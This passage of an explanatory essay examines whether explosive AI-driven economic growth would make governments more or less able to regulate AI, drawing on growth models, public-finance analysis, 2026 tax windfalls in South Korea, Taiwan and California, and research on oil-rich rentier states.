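# Would explosive AI-driven growth make governments more or less able to regulate AI?

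## What is explosive growth, and what does a government need in order to regulate?

Explosive growth is growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The term comes from a small literature by economists and AI researchers on what would happen to the economy if machines could do most of the work that people do now. Governments have begun to regulate AI by testing models, requiring reports from developers and restricting some uses. No economy has grown at 30% a year for long, so evidence on whether such growth would make regulating AI easier or harder has to come from slower cases, such as oil discoveries, industrial booms, financial crashes and the AI politics of 2025 and 2026.

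The 30% threshold appears in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, defines it more precisely. World output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

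| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Size after 4 years | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.08 times | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 2.9 times | 13.8 times |

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for a century and a half, and China came close to 10% in its fastest decades. At 30% a year, an economy would nearly triple during one four-year presidential term.

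### Why some models predict it

Davidson's argument starts with the history of economic growth. For most of the past ten thousand years, more output meant more food, which supported more people. More people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. This feedback loop ended around 1880, because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady since.

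Ordinary investment cannot restart the loop, because labour is the one major input that money cannot quickly increase. A country that keeps buying laptops eventually runs out of people to use them, and more laptops add nothing. AI that could replace people in most tasks would change this. A country would spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of extra workers. Output would rise, and part of the increase would pay for still more chips and robots. Economists call an input that can be built up through investment in this way "accumulable".

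Ideas make the loop stronger, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. Doubling the workers and machines doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where $A$ is the level of technology and $K$ is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. The exponent $\beta$ measures how strongly output responds to $K$; at $\beta = 1$, doubling $K$ doubles output. Research raises $A$, but with diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if $\beta$ and the return to research add up to more than 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate the return to research in the US economy at about 0.32, so any $\beta$ above about 0.68 is enough.

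They also calculate growth assuming no new ideas. At 2023 hardware prices, and on a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, an AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested around 20% of its income could then reach 30% growth just by adding such workers. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation as that estimate, which is within the range of serious estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

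A newer paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity isn't literal, since every model of this kind stops applying at some point, but the result suggests that growth could take off before automation reaches every sector.

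In their review of these models, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. The fall in the labour share matters a great deal for public finance.

### Reasons for doubt

Most economists who object to the case for explosive growth point to bottlenecks. In *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares the economy to an assembly line that moves at the pace of its slowest worker. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links" and estimates their effect using a model calibrated to seventy years of US data. It finds that if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of output, total output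 would rise by less than a fifth. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that even partial automation could bring a huge one-off gain. In one of their examples, people keep 10% of tasks, machines do the rest almost without limit, and output rises a hundredfold, which is equivalent to 30% growth a year for about seventeen years. But the example assumes that everyone whose job is automated moves into the remaining tasks. Without that move, the same review's formulas give a tenfold gain, which would sustain 30% growth for less than nine years. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for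 another, and nobody has measured that for an economy anything like the one in question.

Adoption may also be slow. Clancy points out that US growth stayed at about 2% through a century of steady automation. In a simple model where machines take over 1% of tasks each year while research gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel out. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that a very large gain spread over eighty years would not count as explosive, but they think the slowest plausible transition would take about thirty to forty years. They expect most of the growth to come at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

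Physical limits are further off. They estimate that humanity could use roughly a thousand times as much energy and a hundred times as much built-up land. A hundredfold expansion at 30% a year takes less than eighteen years, so explosive growth would be possible but short-lived unless people learned to use land more efficiently. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that demand also limits growth, because people tire of pizza however cheaply a pizzeria can make it, and what the pizzeria has learned does not help much with making hamburgers.

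Estimates of the chance of explosive growth differ widely. Given AI that can do most or all human tasks, Clancy puts the chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate, for at least a decade, at 10 to 20%, and Tamay Besiroglu puts it at 65%. Davidson puts the chance of reaching the 30% threshold at more than a third. These are judgements about models far outside the range where anyone has tested them, and the gap between 10% and 65% shows that the models do little to narrow the estimates.

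Measured growth in 2026 is still ordinary. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% this year (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), a rate that would double output in about 23 years. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Investment in AI equipment contributed to that strong growth (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026), but it was only one quarter, and the rate had been just 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

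Governments may need to regulate AI even while growth is slow. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. A society has to automate nearly every link in the chain to get rich from AI, while someone with a very capable hacking model needs to break only one, such as the financial system, to do serious damage. If Jones is right, governments will need to be good at overseeing AI some time before growth brings them any extra revenue.

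### Money, expertise, independence and speed

Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions "state capacity". This includes raising taxes, enforcing laws and running competent agencies. Fiscal capacity is the part of state capacity that covers raising revenue. The ability to regulate a particular industry is narrower than state capacity, and can usefully be split into four parts.

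The simplest need is money. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. An agency needs money on that scale to pay for the computing power and staff that such testing requires.

Expertise is harder to buy. To judge whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, an agency needs people who can design the test and notice when the result is misleading. Most of those people work for AI developers. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research.

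Independence means that the agency can reach and act on conclusions that the industry dislikes. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute gained access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it evaluates. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. Industries can weaken oversight through instrumental or structural power. Instrumental power is influence that an industry gains by acting on politics, through lobbying, donations or hiring officials. Structural power is influence that an industry has because jobs, growth or tax revenue depend on it. It works even without lobbying, because a finance minister can see what a slump in the sector would do to the budget.

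To regulate AI, a government also needs to act quickly. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that had barely covered them.

The four parts are poor substitutes for one another. A well-funded agency may produce excellent reports that change nothing if it lacks independence, and even an independent agency has to take the companies' word for what their models can do if it has no engineers.

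All four also have to be measured against the size of the industry. Suppose an agency with a budget of $100 million oversees an industry with revenue of $100 billion, so it has one dollar for every thousand the industry takes in. If its budget doubles while the industry grows tenfold, it has one dollar for every five thousand, a fifth of the earlier ratio. The agency may well be weaker despite its larger budget, because it competes with the industry for the same engineers and faces it in court. The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because the cost of oversight depends partly on the number of companies and models, and ten times the revenue does not require ten times as many safety tests.

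When Erdil and Besiroglu discuss whether official statistics would register explosive growth, they expect statistical agencies' budgets to grow roughly in line with the economy. They offer no evidence for this. Even if regulators' budgets did keep pace with the economy, they would still fall behind a sector that grew faster. Outdated figures can also shrink an agency's share without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose a legislature sets an agency's budget at a fixed share of national output but uses figures that are two years old. The agency would get 4% less than intended if the economy grew 2% a year, and 41% less if it grew 30% a year.

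### Which way the causation runs

Regulation affects growth, so if explosive growth arrives and AI rules are weak wherever it does, that won't show that growth weakened them. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, holds that intense regulation could be enough to prevent a massive acceleration. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, forbid AI to work in hospitals or courts without human supervision, or read copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data. If explosive growth does happen, the rules were therefore probably permissive to begin with.

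Suppose, for illustration, that half of all possible worlds start with strict AI rules and half with lax ones. Growth explodes in 10% of the strict worlds and 60% of the lax ones, and has no effect on the rules afterwards. An observer who looks only at the worlds with explosive growth will find lax rules in six out of seven of them, and could wrongly conclude that growth weakened regulation, when those rules were lax before growth began.

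The size of the distortion depends on how well regulation can hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, because AI's economic and military value gives governments strong reasons to allow it, and cheaper training makes a ban harder to enforce every year. They cite Britain's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. In the example, if growth exploded in 50% of the strict worlds instead of 10%, the observer would find lax rules in only six cases out of eleven, close to the even split it began with.

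Davidson adds that one country removing the obstacles to growth would be enough for explosive growth to occur. Explosive growth would then be evidence about the rules in the most permissive large economy, but would reveal little about the rules in other countries, some of which might regulate strictly and grow more slowly.

The kind of regulation also matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI work is the final weak link, because if machines do 99% of the work and people must still verify the last 1%, the economy can move no faster than the people who verify. On that view, explosive growth is nearly incompatible with laws that require a person to approve each important decision, but compatible with rules that take little time to follow, such as a duty to report accidents or to protect a model from theft. A government that chooses permissive rules does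 not lose the ability to write stricter ones by doing so, though outsiders can mistake the choice for inability.

The power of the technology may drive both growth and politics, which complicates the question further. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that if AI turns out to matter less to the economy, regulating it might meet fewer obstacles because less money would be at stake. That is a conjecture, and they list how a technology's value affects attempts to restrain it as an open question.

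For these reasons, simply comparing fast-growing and slow-growing places cannot show how growth affects regulation. Better evidence comes from following one government before and after its economy speeds up, or from studying growth that was unrelated to the rules in force. For example, a jump in the world oil price can speed up growth in an exporting country, and that country's regulators did not cause the jump. But oil is a very different industry from AI, so the effect of growth is clearer in such cases but somewhat less relevant to AI.

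### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that growth strengthens oversight. Fast growth would bring governments a windfall, a large gain in income that they did little to produce. Some of the AI companies' profits would probably be economic rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to attract the investment or work that earned it. A government can in principle tax rent without shrinking the industry. It could use the revenue to hire engineers, buy computing power and use AI in its own inspections. If this hypothesis is right, tax revenue should rise at least as fast as output, and regulators' budgets and salaries should keep up with the industry's. History should also show that countries that suddenly became rich built more capable states, on the whole, and that legislatures tighten rules in good times, when they have the most money to do so.

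The rival hypothesis is that growth entrenches the industry. It has a precedent in the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government or slower development. If this hypothesis is right, we should expect government revenue to lag behind output as income shifts from wages to profits. We should also expect governments to go easier on AI companies as jobs and budgets come to depend on them, and the companies' political spending to grow faster than the budgets of the agencies that oversee them. Rules would tighten mainly after a crash or disaster opened a reform window, a short period in which a previously blocked policy change becomes politically possible. Under this hypothesis, an agency could have ten times its present budget and still have less freedom to use it than it has now.

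## Would governments collect more money?

If the world economy grew by 30% a year, governments would almost certainly collect more money than they do now. They might still collect a smaller share of the economy, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits, and AI that replaces workers shifts income from wages to profits.

Government revenue can rise while falling as a share of output, as a hypothetical economy shows. Output is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and the government taxes labour income at 35% and capital income at 15%. AI then doubles output to 200, while the labour share halves from 60% to 30%.

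| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 140 |
| Tax on labour income (35%) | 21 | 21 |
| Tax on capital income (15%) | 6 | 21 |
| Total revenue | 27 | 42 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 27% | 21% |
| Capital income after tax | 34 | 119 |

The government has 56% more to spend, so it could hire about 50% more inspectors. But it now collects 35 cents for every dollar that owners of capital keep after tax, down from 79 cents. For a regulator that competes for staff with the companies they own, this relative decline may matter more than the larger budget.

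Nobody changed a tax rate in this example. Revenue as a share of output is

$$\tau_K + (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,s_L$$

where $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ are the tax rates on labour and capital and $s_L$ is the labour share. With the rates above, each point off the labour share costs the government a fifth of a point of output. The fall stops at 15%, the rate on capital, when wages have disappeared altogether. In absolute terms, then, growth eventually wins. Once output has grown by 80%, the government collects more than it did at the start even if nobody earns a wage, and at 30% a year that takes a little over two years. After ten years of such growth, a 15% tax on capital alone would bring in 7.7 times the original revenue. All this assumes that the government really does collect 15% of capital income, which is probably the weakest assumption in the example.

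### How a bigger economy can leave a tighter budget

A government can collect more and still be short of money if its spending grows too. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, work out when that would happen in Europe. They start from an identity for the primary deficit, which is the gap between spending and revenue before interest payments. As a share of the economy, the deficit is

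$$b = s_E - \left[\tau_K + (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,s_L\right] - \tau_c(1 - s_E) - x$$

Here $s_E$ is spending on public services, $\tau_c$ is the tax rate on private consumption, and the square brackets contain the revenue formula from the invented economy. The last term, $x$, is everything else, mainly other taxes minus pensions and other cash benefits, and is held constant. With tax rates fixed, AI can widen the deficit in two ways. It can lower $s_L$, which moves income to the lower tax rate, or raise $s_E$ by making public services more expensive relative to everything else. Economists call the second effect Baumol's cost disease. A nurse's pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, even if the nurse can't treat more patients than before.

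The model has a market sector and a public-service sector, which covers administration, education, health and social work. Each sector consists of many tasks, some of which machines can do while people do the rest, and AI moves tasks from people to machines. Firms can rent as much capital as they like at a fixed world price, so when more tasks become automatable, capital flows in and output and wages rise. Wages rise by less than output, so labour's share of income falls.

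The numbers come from EU data for 2023. Workers receive 46% of income in the market sector and 78% in public services, which make up 18% of the economy. The effective tax rate is 37.0% on labour and 19.6% on capital. Moving a task to a machine is assumed to save 20% of its cost at first, a figure taken from other research on AI.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If public services expand as much as people would want at their higher incomes, the deficit widens by 0.87% of the economy. Nearly all of that comes from the change in the tax base, and less than 0.1 percentage points from the cost disease. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%, which implies that combined receipts from taxes on wages and capital income grow by about 9.5%, less than output.

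If the government instead keeps public services exactly as they were, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of the economy. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The government would therefore have spare money only if it withheld about a third of the extra schooling and health care that voters would like. Funding for an AI regulator would have to compete with those demands.

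Surprisingly, the deficit grows slightly more if machines also take over public-service tasks. It rises by 0.92 points when they take over 5% of those tasks, compared with 0.83 when they take over none. Services get cheaper, but the extra growth makes people want more of them, and more income moves from wages to capital.

The benchmark result depends heavily on how the model treats cash benefits. If pensions and other benefits rise only with prices, spending on them falls by about 2 percentage points as a share of the economy, which more than offsets the 0.87. But the model also assumes full employment, and Bastani and colleagues expect that job losses would make the budget worse than they estimate.

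The growth in this model is also far from explosive. Output rises once, by 12%, which an economy growing at 30% a year would match in about five months. Even in the largest scenario, where machines take over another 10% of tasks in both sectors, output rises by only 31%, or roughly one year of explosive growth. The deficit widens by 1.85 points in that scenario. The model compares two situations without tracing the change from one to the other, so it can't show what would happen over several such years in a row.

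The tax rates can still give a rough idea of the extreme case. If the labour share fell to zero and spending stayed constant as a share of the economy, the gap would be about 9% of the economy. A government could close it by taxing capital at about 29% instead of 20%. That is a large but conceivable increase, so the important question is whether governments could sustain a higher tax on capital.

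### What could replace taxes on wages

According to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. Korinek and Lockwood's technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), examines what a government should tax instead as AI takes over work. It divides the change into two stages. In the first, labour matters less and less to production, but people still consume most of what the economy makes. In the second, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and also absorb a growing part of it, for example by building more data centres and power plants.

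Raising taxes on wages fails already in the first stage. A higher rate takes more of each wage but also discourages work, and at some rate the two effects balance and revenue peaks. Korinek and Lockwood calculate this peak as a share of output:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{Y} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the capital share, so $1-\alpha$ is the labour share, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut their work when tax takes more of their pay. The numerator reflects the fact that a tax on wages can't raise more than total wages. As the capital share approaches 100%, the revenue-maximising tax rate also approaches 100%, but revenue as a share of output falls towards zero.

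Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. With a labour share of 60%, taxes on wages could raise at most 46% of output. The limit falls to 26% of output at a labour share of 30%, and to 9.5% at a share of 10%. It could still rise in absolute terms, as they note. If output grew tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, the limit would roughly double, from 46 units to 95, but the government would have to tax wages at 95% to reach it.

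For the first stage they recommend taxing consumption. A constant tax on spending reaches people whether they live off wages or existing wealth, and it doesn't penalise saving. The rate would have to be high, at about 37.5% if the United States replaced all its taxes with this one. The tax could include one on the AI services that consumers buy, which would work like a sales tax. They advise against taxing computing power or robots at this stage, because that would discourage investment.

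Economic rent is the other promising tax base. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, datasets that nobody can reproduce, and the monopoly profits that a concentrated AI industry might earn. Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. A company that earns enormous profits on a successful model may have had a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a tax that ignores that risk would discourage the next attempt. Bastani and colleagues add that rents would ease the pressure on budgets only if governments taxed them more heavily than ordinary capital income.

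In the second stage, even a consumption tax misses much of the economy, because AI systems reinvest what they earn. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4% a year. Explosive growth wouldn't necessarily lead to this stage, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation most income isn't invested, so people can still consume it and governments can tax it.

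Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic had no input into the tax policy article. The article's advice not to tax computing power suits leading AI companies, but its advice to tax monopoly profits heavily does not.

The theory suggests that governments wouldn't run out of things to tax, but they would need different taxes, and new taxes take time to pass and collect. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and an economy growing 30% a year would more than double in that time.

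### Will the labour share really collapse?

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. It also calculates that US tax revenue, starting at about $4.7 trillion with a labour share of 57%, would fall only if the labour share dropped to roughly 52% in a single year. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year.

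ITIF is right about dollar revenue, and explosive growth makes its case stronger. If the economy in its model grew by 30% a year, revenue would fall in the first year only if the labour share dropped from 57% to below about 34%. By the fourth year, revenue would be above its starting level even with no labour income. The model also exaggerates the losses, because it assumes that taxes on profits don't rise when income shifts from wages to profits.

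Revenue also matters as a share of the economy. In ITIF's ten-year case, revenue ends at its starting level while the economy grows by more than half. The government's share of output therefore falls by more than a third, the same pattern as in the invented economy.

ITIF's figures put the labour share between 57% and 64% since the 1950s. ITIF calls this "relatively stable", which is a little too reassuring, since the 2023 value of 57% is at the bottom of that range. Bastani and colleagues cite research that found that the share of corporate income going to workers worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. These declines are slow. Even at 0.2 points a year, the upper end of the range that Bastani and colleagues derive from such studies, the labour share would take more than a century to halve.

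Nothing in the record points to a collapse, but the record also contains no explosive growth, and the two absences are probably linked. Most models that produce growth of 30% a year assume that machines can replace people in nearly all tasks, and the same assumption makes the labour share fall. If people stay essential in many tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links, wages and the tax base could hold up, but growth would be slower. ITIF's forecast is therefore a reason to doubt that explosive growth will happen, but it is weaker evidence of what governments would collect if it did.

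### Profits that can move

The invented government kept collecting 15% of capital income however large that income became, but real governments compete for capital. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, points out that production could move between countries much more easily once it depends less on human workers. Taxing AI in one country might then push it into countries with lower taxes. Regulating AI might also push it abroad, so a government could face the threat of relocation over both taxes and safety rules. Kranz raises this as a possibility at the end of a paper on trade policy and doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

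In the invented economy, capital income rose by 100. If all of that went to foreign owners or subsidiaries abroad that the government couldn't tax, revenue would be 27, the same as before output doubled. That would be 13.5% of the new output, below the assumed floor of 15%.

Bastani and colleagues run a similar test on the EU. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, and pay tax on it only at home, the deficit widens by 2.9% of the economy in the benchmark scenario. It widens even if public services stay fixed, which had been the favourable case. If the tax applies where companies use the capital, the deficit widens by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 when they don't. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so this case is realistic for Europe. The rules on where profits are taxed may therefore matter more to European budgets than the tax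 rate.

Korinek and Lockwood call for international coordination, possibly initiated by the countries that lead in AI. Those countries have the least to gain from dividing the tax revenue differently, since the profits already arise in their territory. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they exempted multinationals based in the United States from its main provisions.

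Data centres are harder to move once companies have built them. Customers are also harder to move, which is another argument for taxing AI services when people buy them. Tax competition would mostly affect where companies build next and where they report their profits. But in an economy that doubles every 2.6 years, most capital at any time is new, so decisions about where to build next would soon determine where nearly all of it is.

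### The windfalls of 2026

The AI boom has already raised some governments' tax revenue sharply. South Korea is the clearest case, because its two largest chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, sell the memory chips that AI data centres need. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026), the finance ministry expects to collect 478.6 trillion won (about $353 billion) in 2026, 28% more than in 2025. It expects corporate tax revenue to rise by 61% and income tax revenue to rise by 17%, the latter partly because of large bonuses in the chip industry.

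The South Korean government did not expect this much tax revenue. In April it was still budgeting for 415.4 trillion won, which was already an upward revision (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). The new forecast is 15.2% higher, an extra $46.6 billion, and *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (Korea Pro, 2026) describes the increase as a chance for the government to borrow less.

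The money also arrived late. Through July, corporate tax receipts had risen by only 4.4 trillion won from a year earlier, less than half the increase in income tax. In September they were nearly triple those of September 2025, and total tax revenue almost doubled, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's tax revenue surges 91.6 pct in September* (2026). The ministry expects more in 2027, when corporate tax should raise 216.7 trillion won and overtake income tax, at 180 trillion. Park (2026), in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, notes that the surge has revived calls for new fiscal rules and a fund to smooth out swings in revenue.

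Even so, companies' profits have grown much faster than public revenue. The ministry puts the two chipmakers' combined operating profit at 638 trillion won in 2026, up sevenfold from 91 trillion. That is an increase of 547 trillion, while tax revenue from the whole country rises by 105 trillion, or a little over a quarter. Even if all the extra revenue came from these two companies, the state would be collecting only 19 won for every 100 they added in profit this year. Part of the gap should close as the later tax payments come in.

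Taiwan, which makes AI chips and servers, has had the fastest growth. Its statistics office expects the economy to grow by 11.05% in 2026, the most in 39 years, and credits demand for AI (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high*, 2026). Tax revenue in August was 28.9% higher than a year earlier. Much of the increase came from a tax on share trading (Hsu, *Tax revenue surges amid boom in stock market*, 2026). That revenue could disappear just as quickly. The government is paying out part of its windfall in cash, at $314 a person (Tom's Hardware, *AI server boom funds $314 universal cash payout in Taiwan*).

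California, home to several of the leading AI companies, has collected $7.7 billion more in taxes than forecast since April (Sisney (2026), in *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*), yet it faces a deficit of $2 billion. State analysts project that the deficit could reach $35 billion a year by 2028–29 if the AI boom ended abruptly in 2027 (Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). The analysts warned in May that revenue from AI companies was hiding a lasting gap between spending and income (Webster (2026), in *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits*). Their latest outlook, the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), includes a section on the risk from the stock market.

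Forecasting such revenue is close to guesswork. Sisney calculates that California would collect about $30 billion more than planned over three budget years if receipts kept running ahead at the current pace. The analysts' main forecast is an extra $11 billion. In the week before Sisney wrote, the S&P 500 share index had fallen by almost 9% and then regained about half of that.

These cases show that a government can collect a lot of money quickly when it can tax very profitable AI suppliers. They don't test the argument about the labour share, because South Korea and Taiwan are selling equipment to companies that build AI, and AI has not yet replaced many of their own workers. Income tax revenue in South Korea is rising, whereas the theory predicts that it would lag. The three places are also among the biggest winners from the boom. A country that buys its AI from abroad is closer to the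 case of foreign-owned capital, where growth can leave the budget worse off.

### What an AI regulator costs

An AI regulator costs very little compared with these sums. Britain gave its AI taskforce £100 million in 2023, about one pound in every 11,000 that the government raised that year. In 2024 the US Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, at most one dollar for every $470,000 of tax revenue in ITIF's $4.7 trillion baseline. South Korea's extra revenue this year, about $77 billion, would pay for some 600 taskforces the size of Britain's.

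A fall in revenue from 27% to 21% of output would therefore not force a government to cut its AI regulator, and a government doesn't need a windfall to create one. Britain could double its spending on AI testing six times and still use only about 0.6% of its revenue. The budgets are small because legislatures chose to keep them small, and legislatures could raise them in a year of ordinary growth.

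Governments could still struggle to match AI companies' pay. They usually set salaries by civil service scales, while AI companies set them by what an engineer is worth to the business. In the invented economy, capital owners' after-tax income grew three and a half times while public revenue grew by about half. A regulator there could afford more engineers at the old salaries, but AI companies could afford to pay engineers much more than the regulator does.

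## Does windfall money build stronger governments?

Explosive growth could give governments far more money for tax offices, courts and inspectors. Oil has already brought some governments this kind of money, and many of their countries still have weak courts and poor schools. The usual explanation is that a government that gets money easily has less reason to become competent. Since about 2010, economists have tested this with much better evidence, mostly from Brazil and Colombia. Their results support part of it, though oil money and AI profits reach governments in different ways.

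### Why easy money might weaken a state

In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran under the Shah as a "rentier state", as Chirkova recounts in *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (2017). A rentier state lives mainly on income from natural resources. A state with an oil field can raise revenue with little more than a contract with an oil company, whereas a state that depends on taxes has to find out what people own and earn, employ officials to collect the tax, and give taxpayers enough in return that they keep paying.

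Such a state may never build property registers or train auditors, and its citizens may not ask where the money went, since it didn't come from their taxes. The Norwegian government's *The importance of taxes for development* similarly argues that income from resources and aid can pay for development in poor countries but does little to build the state's institutions. Hiring more officials doesn't solve the problem. Chirkova cites a World Bank calculation that up to 80% of citizens in the Gulf states worked in the public sector during the 1990s, and she treats such jobs mainly as a way of handing out oil money.

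Besley and Persson (2009), in *State Capacity, Conflict and Development*, turn the argument into a model. The population consists of two equal groups, one of which holds power. The ruling group decides whom to tax, what to spend the money on, and whether to invest in fiscal capacity, which in the model is the highest tax rate the state is able to collect. Auditors and registers cost money now and raise that ceiling later, when the other group may be in charge. The ruling group therefore has to estimate what a unit of future revenue will be worth to its own members:

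$$E(\lambda) = \phi\,\alpha + 2(1-\phi)(1-\gamma)$$

Here $\phi$ is the chance that the country will urgently need something that benefits everyone, such as defence against an invader, and $\alpha$ is the value of a unit spent on it. If no such need arises, whoever rules gives the revenue to its own group. The group is half the population, so if it is still in power, each member gets two units for every unit raised per person. $\gamma$ is the chance that it has lost power. Members also pay tax, so investing makes sense only if $E(\lambda)$ is above 1.

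Suppose the chance of a common threat is 10% and $\alpha$ is 3.

| Chance of losing power | Who gets the money if there is no threat | Value of a unit of future revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | The ruling group | 1.56 |
| 70% | The ruling group | 0.84 |
| 70% | Everyone equally | 1.20 |

A group that will probably lose power and expects its rivals to keep everything won't invest in a tax system, because only its rivals would benefit. If courts, parliament or electoral rules force every government to share equally, the group gets the same share in or out of power, so investing is worthwhile again. Besley and Persson leave such rules out of this version of the model but include them in related work, where they call institutions that force sharing "cohesive".

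Raising the tax ceiling by one point is worth $w\,[E(\lambda)-1]$ to the ruling group, where $w$ is private income. Oil revenue goes straight to the government and isn't in the formula, so adding an oil field to an otherwise unchanged economy wouldn't change the incentive to raise the ceiling. The incentive weakens when oil makes up a large share of the economy. If two countries each have a total income of 100, but private income is 90 in one and 50 in the other, raising the ceiling is worth 44% less in the second. Rents can do further damage by making power worth fighting over. In an extension of the model, heavy dependence on resources can lead to conflict, low income and a weak state all at once.

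Cohesive institutions can outweigh the effect of oil. With the numbers above, the oil-dependent country would still invest if it had to share revenue equally. The other country would not invest if its ruling group expected to lose power to rivals who would take everything.

In another extension, a government that can't tax profits properly may instead use its rules to decide who earns them, for example by protecting favoured companies from competition. Its tax system then stays weak because the rules already redistribute income. If this happened during an AI boom, a government might issue many licences and restrictions that had little to do with safety.

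### Where Brazil's oil money went

Comparing countries can't settle this, since bad government may be the reason a country has little but oil to sell. Brazil's municipalities offer a better test. By law, Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pays close to 10% of the value of its output in royalties, and about 30% of the royalties go to municipalities. For offshore oil, much of a municipality's share depends on how its borders extend out to sea, which mayors can't influence.

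*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. After controlling for geography, the two groups looked similar in 1970, before nearly all of the offshore discoveries. By 2000 the oil areas had more money, and they reported spending 18 cents of each extra Brazilian real from oil on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households.

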